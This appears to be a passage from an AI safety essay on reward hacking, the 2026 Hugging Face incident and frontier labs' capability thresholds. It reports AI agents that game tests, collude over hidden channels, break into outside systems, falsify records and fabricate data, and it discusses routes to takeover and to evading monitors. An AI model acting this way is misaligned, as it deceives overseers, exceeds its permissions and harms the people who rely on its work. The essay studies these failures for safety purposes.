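*BAITBENCH* (2026) found a smaller effect of instructions. It gave seven frontier agents machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1% of the runs counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid, which is stronger evidence of deliberate hacking than the high rate alone.

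METR's tests also suggest that newer models have not stopped cheating. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, but not the tests that combined features as a real user would. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

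The gap between the two scores also grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size was only a rough predictor. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent may also fail the hidden tests because it can't make the features work together. A weak agent could have a large gap without knowing anything was wrong. But some cases look deliberate. One agent's supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table containing memorized test inputs, which would be hard to write by accident.

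These findings are compatible if more capable models have fewer accidental failures but find exploits more easily. None of the benchmarks tests that explanation directly. The differences between Claude models and between prompts suggest that training and instructions matter as well as ability.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why. The three investigators, two from METR and the third Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI.

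OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each task allowed only one method of finding a secret code, and the benchmark's creators estimate that this method couldn't work in 30% to 40% of the tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They soon worked out how to generate the codes, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained code. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this scorer worked.

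As far as the investigators understand, the scorer didn't read those records, and the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the codes they already had. The attack did nothing to raise their real score, so plain overoptimization is a poor description of it. The agents were acting on a mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

Overoptimization during training may still have produced the tendency to act this way. OpenAI has said agents were using unauthorized message boards in training from May. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose.

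The agents also knew they were breaking the rules. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part. One refused to participate, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But such doubts rarely limited what the agents did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

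The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

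Scheming would require the agents to be hiding a long-term aim from their overseers. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, and some falsified parts of their own records as a test. But they reasoned about hiding from people only rarely and weakly, and they seemed to be trying to pass the benchmark. On this evidence, the incident was deliberate reward hacking by many agents working together.

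Mallen considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers partly because each copy cares only about its own task. The agents' cooperation is worrying because it casts doubt on that reason. They shared what they learned with no clear benefit to themselves, and some gave up their own attempt so that others could learn from the result.

The conflict is only partial. Several of the agents that made such sacrifices thought they had already spoiled their own chances. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Mallen expects copies to report one another only if doing so earns a reward, and these agents had no reason to think it would.

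### From chasing a score to losing control

The attack ended within days, once many of the agents had stopped running and Hugging Face had locked out the rest. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, describes three ways besides Potemkin work that fitness-seeking could lead to a catastrophe: instability, manipulation and outcome enforcement. He says his analysis is speculative.

Instability means that an AI's motives change while it is in use. One copy might adopt an ambitious long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. It might also realize that nobody is giving out rewards any more and have to work out what it wants instead. The copy could then spread its goal through shared memory or messages. Long-term goals spread more easily this way because a copy with such a goal has a reason to recruit others, whereas a copy that wants only a high score on its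 current task has little reason to influence later copies.

Mallen's example of a trait spreading is the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. The agents at OpenAI showed that many copies can quickly find a hidden channel and join a common project. But that project concerned the benchmark, so the incident is evidence that motives could spread between copies, not that ambitious motives will arise.

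Manipulation is possible because many fitness-seekers want something that is easy to provide, such as a high score. Developers can offer this, but so can a person or another AI that is trying to take power. Mallen thinks this might work even without contact, since an AI might help whoever it expects to be in charge later, hoping to be rewarded afterward. An earlier Redwood Research post speculates that fitness-seekers with longer horizons might then behave much like schemers. Mallen considers such incentives plausible but very uncertain.

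In outcome enforcement, the AI takes control to make sure it gets what it wants. Mallen somewhat doubts that a system that only wants a good score on its current task would take over the world to get it. But he argues that people are unpredictable, particularly during rapid AI progress, and that a sufficiently powerful system might find force more reliable than their cooperation. He also doubts that a system capable of this would still be a fitness-seeker, since competition and reflection might have given it more ambitious motives by then.

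Developers could themselves turn a short-sighted reward-seeker into a schemer by training against each case of cheating they see. This training can leave the hidden cases in place, and it may also select for systems that behave well until they have more influence.

Mallen suggests that developers could limit hidden communication between copies and assign smaller tasks, which give a system less opportunity to take control. They could also give a fitness-seeker most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, so that it has less reason to accept another offer or use force. He regards this last idea as speculative and doesn't expect it to work indefinitely as systems become more capable. The early cheating might also help if it persuades developers to slow down and spend more on safety.

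### Whether such a catastrophe would be non-strategic

In outcome enforcement, the system may still pursue only the reward it learned to seek, but it plans against the people who could withhold that reward. In the kind of instability Mallen fears, the system acquires a new aim and may plan to spread it. In both cases, the system would be strategic by the time people lost control.

Manipulation comes closest to a non-strategic failure, because the manipulated system may have no wider plan of its own, but it would still knowingly help someone else act against its overseers. If it didn't understand what it was helping to do, its failure could be non-strategic, but the catastrophe would depend on whoever was manipulating it.

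Describing only this final stage would leave out much of the cause, because the problem would have begun in ordinary training against an imperfect reward, before the system had any plan. In Mallen's view, preventing fitness-seeking could still have averted the catastrophe. During that earlier stage, developers could improve the reward or use inoculation prompting without having to outwit the system.

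## What follows for threat models based on strategic-capability thresholds

A threat model describes how a system could cause harm, and developers use it to decide what to test for and when to act. In many threat models, misalignment counts as dangerous only once a system can plan against its overseers.

Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe is an influential example. It concerns systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, and strategic awareness means understanding what one could do with power over people. Carlsmith limits his argument to systems with all three properties, but he doesn't claim that other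 systems are harmless.

### What triggers action at three companies

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit threshold of this kind. In version 3.1, a model reaches the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level when it can discover and use details of its deployment setting, and evade basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses. If it judges that risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

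Google also sets two higher levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google also prepares a safety case at these levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

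OpenAI has no equivalent trigger for stealth. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company commits to preparing for risks that are "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards are only research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

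A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It applies to models in external use, and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that result from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond the law.

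The threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the main "risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" (policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on LessWrong). Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026.

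In its *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed no significant risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its evidence includes tests of sandbagging in research and of strategies for subverting oversight. These tests suit a report on sabotage, but they don't measure whether a model that isn't trying to sabotage anything does sound work.

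### The case for thresholds

Google sets its critical capability levels by tracing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. It accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of these levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. For misalignment, one necessary capability is evading oversight. People can switch off, retrain or withdraw a model that can't evade oversight, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the harm should be limited and recoverable.

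Developers can also use thresholds to decide where to focus their effort. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company requires it for training and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring much weaker models this way would use a lot of computing power and probably prevent little harm.

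A company can also test for a capability before release and commit in advance to a response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that combine capability evaluations with conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. Such a rule is much harder to write for work that might be wrong in some unknown way.

Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, gives another reason to focus on systems with goals. He suspects that fixed habits, such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, are less dangerous than fitness-seeking because they involve less ambition and may break down outside the situations in which the model learned them.

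These are good reasons to focus on capable systems, but not all of them support waiting until systems are capable of stealth. In the model by Marklund and colleagues, great competence leads to catastrophe without any deception, so a threshold for general competence would fit that result better.

### Work that nobody checks

The argument that harm below the threshold is recoverable depends on people knowing when to switch a system off. A stealth test measures whether a model can get past a monitor, not whether its work is correct when nobody checks it. A model could fail every attempt to evade a monitor, always try its best, and still write persuasive but mistaken safety research because its training rewarded whatever reviewers liked.

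In one of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a user asked a model for earnings figures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. Monitors look for unauthorized actions like using the keys. But making up the figures required no long-term plan, and for anyone who relied on them, it could have done more harm than using the keys.

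OpenAI released these reports along with a new disclosure procedure, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident for investigation, whatever the model's capability level. The procedure covers some failures that thresholds miss, but only if an employee notices them.

The criteria in the Preparedness Framework leave a similar gap. A slow decline in the quality of safety research could meet the last criterion by being irremediable. But it would probably not meet the criterion of being measurable, since the decline is most dangerous when nobody has a good measure of quality. The governance framework doesn't clearly cover this case either, because a model that does poor research inside the company isn't circumventing oversight.

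Google comes closest to covering this case. Its first research level depends on what people have achieved with AI, not only on what a model can do in a test. Google says these levels are meant to identify when AI research capabilities could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. But the level measures how fast AI progresses, not whether safety research is keeping up. A laboratory could also rely on AI for its safety work before AI had substantially accelerated progress.

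Thresholds also depend on who decides whether a model has reached them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes the new version as an improvement but notes that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That judgement now matters in practice. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Google's conclusion that it can't rule out that this model, without safeguards, is approaching the stealth level. Besides thresholds, Google's safety report on the model assesses its alignment and the overall risk of losing control. Mowshowitz thinks such broad assessments work well in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to appear safe.

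### Known misalignment below the threshold

A threshold for stealth also doesn't help developers decide what to do about a fitness-seeking model they have already detected. Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated container. A model that seeks only reward on its current task should set that reward to the maximum, even if it understands that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. The test can fail if the model doesn't believe the offer, but developers would probably have other evidence, such as a low score on a second signal kept out of training.

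Developers in a race who found the problem would have three bad options: deploy a model they know is misaligned, fall behind their competitors, or train against the warning signs and risk turning the model into a schemer. Mallen thinks competition might push them to take that risk. The model might then reach the stealth threshold because of how developers responded to an earlier, visible fault. A safety report that covered only scheming would leave out the stage at which they could most easily have prevented this.

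### Danger without a plot

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether more capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving incoherently. The paper divides a model's error on a task into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. It defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. In the tasks studied, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

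This suggests that some serious failures will look more like industrial accidents than plots, and a test for covert planning wouldn't predict them. But it is only indirect evidence about overoptimization, which mostly produces bias rather than incoherent errors. If training rewards a model for overselling its work, the model will tend to do so every time. Developers can find incoherent errors by running a task several times and comparing the answers, but this may miss errors that training has reinforced, because they can appear in every answer.

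In 2024, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that developers were very unlikely to produce a schemer merely by scaling up language models and adding light RLHF. He made an exception for training that deliberately makes AI agentic and autonomous, which he thought could be a very bad idea. He also accepted that stronger reinforcement learning increases the risk of scheming. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so his argument is less reassuring about today's models than about those of 2024.

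Turner's other worries don't depend on whether models scheme. He fears that people will build agents out of language models and give them large projects, and that competition will push companies to automate economic decisions. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that this pressure would lead towards gradual disempowerment even if developers had solved alignment. A capability threshold is a poor warning of this, because the danger grows as people hand over more decisions, even if the models stay the same.

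### Triggers based on use

Developers could instead act when the way they use a system becomes risky. One measure is how much of its work they accept without an independent check. Monitoring use could also help with strategic systems, since Mallen considers a takeover a more plausible way to get a high reward if the model regards its whole deployment as one long task. Two copies of a model with identical test results can therefore pose different risks if they are used differently.

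A second measure is whether people can undo the system's errors. Google already considers the scope of a deployment when it assesses risk, but generally only after a model has reached one of the company's capability thresholds. The third measure is how long an independent check takes to reveal an error. Developers could turn these last two measures into a rule that nobody takes an irreversible step based on a system's work until a check that could have shown the work to be wrong is complete.

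All three measures have practical problems. Companies may not know how much work their employees approve without reading it. Much unchecked work, such as a draft advertisement, is harmless, so the rule should apply only above some minimum level of possible harm. Triggers based on reliance would also miss some strategic failures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and nobody was relying on their work. Developers therefore need capability thresholds as well.

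OpenAI has proposed some rules that focus on whether people can follow what AI is doing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes its plan for international technical standards on AI research done by AI. OpenAI warns that people could lose practical control if they can no longer understand the research they are supposed to oversee. The plan includes rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, but leaves governments to decide whether to adopt the standards.

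InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and the conditions for passing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

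This proposal doesn't require evidence of scheming. But OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much work people have delegated.

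### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. They would have to give evidence of safety even if no test had found a dangerous capability. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

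OpenAI proposes to address overoptimization at its source. Its first line of defence is to avoid rewarding exploits during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would use AI agents and manual review to clean up training data, and would adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit the environment. They would also hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. The proposal also includes tamper-proof records and monitoring that can automatically pause a training run.

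Like other patches, these steps work only against exploits that someone can recognize. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the finished model, when people begin to rely on its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for later stages, including alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use. A safety case could require evidence that a model's research is sound, as well as evidence that the model won't escape or attack anything. But if the model writes much of that evidence, the safety case could itself become Potemkin work.

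OpenAI had already delayed a run in this way in August, when it held back its largest planned run until smaller ones had provided "more evidence of alignment", Help Net Security reports. But like OpenAI's other pauses in 2026, this delay followed alarming events, in this case the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### Two models in one laboratory

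Suppose a laboratory uses two models. The weaker one can't evade even simple monitors and writes 400 safety analyses a year, which the laboratory uses to decide how to train its next system. The stronger one has reached Google's stealth level, but it only proposes code changes in an isolated environment, and an engineer tests and reviews each change before anyone uses it.

| | Weaker model's safety analyses | Stronger model's code changes |
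|---|---|---|
| Work accepted without an independent check | Most | None |
| When errors are likely to appear | After the next system is running | Usually before anyone uses the code |
| Whether people can undo the harm | Perhaps not | Usually |
| Response under a stealth threshold | None | Risk assessment and perhaps more monitoring |
| Response under a trigger based on use | Independent review before anyone relies on the analyses | None beyond the existing review |

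Each trigger misses a risk. The stronger model might hide a flaw that the engineer's tests don't catch, so it needs monitoring even though people check all of its work. The weaker model can't hide anything on purpose, but its errors could shape a system that people can't withdraw.

The laboratory could reduce the second risk without checking everything. Suppose 40 of the 400 analyses contain a serious error, and outside experts examine a random sample of 20. On average, the sample will include two faulty analyses. If the experts recognize every error in the sample, they have only about a 12% chance of finding none, so the laboratory would probably learn that it has a problem. If they recognize only half of the errors, that chance rises to about 35%. If training has left only the kinds of error that these experts overlook, they could check all 400 analyses and find nothing.
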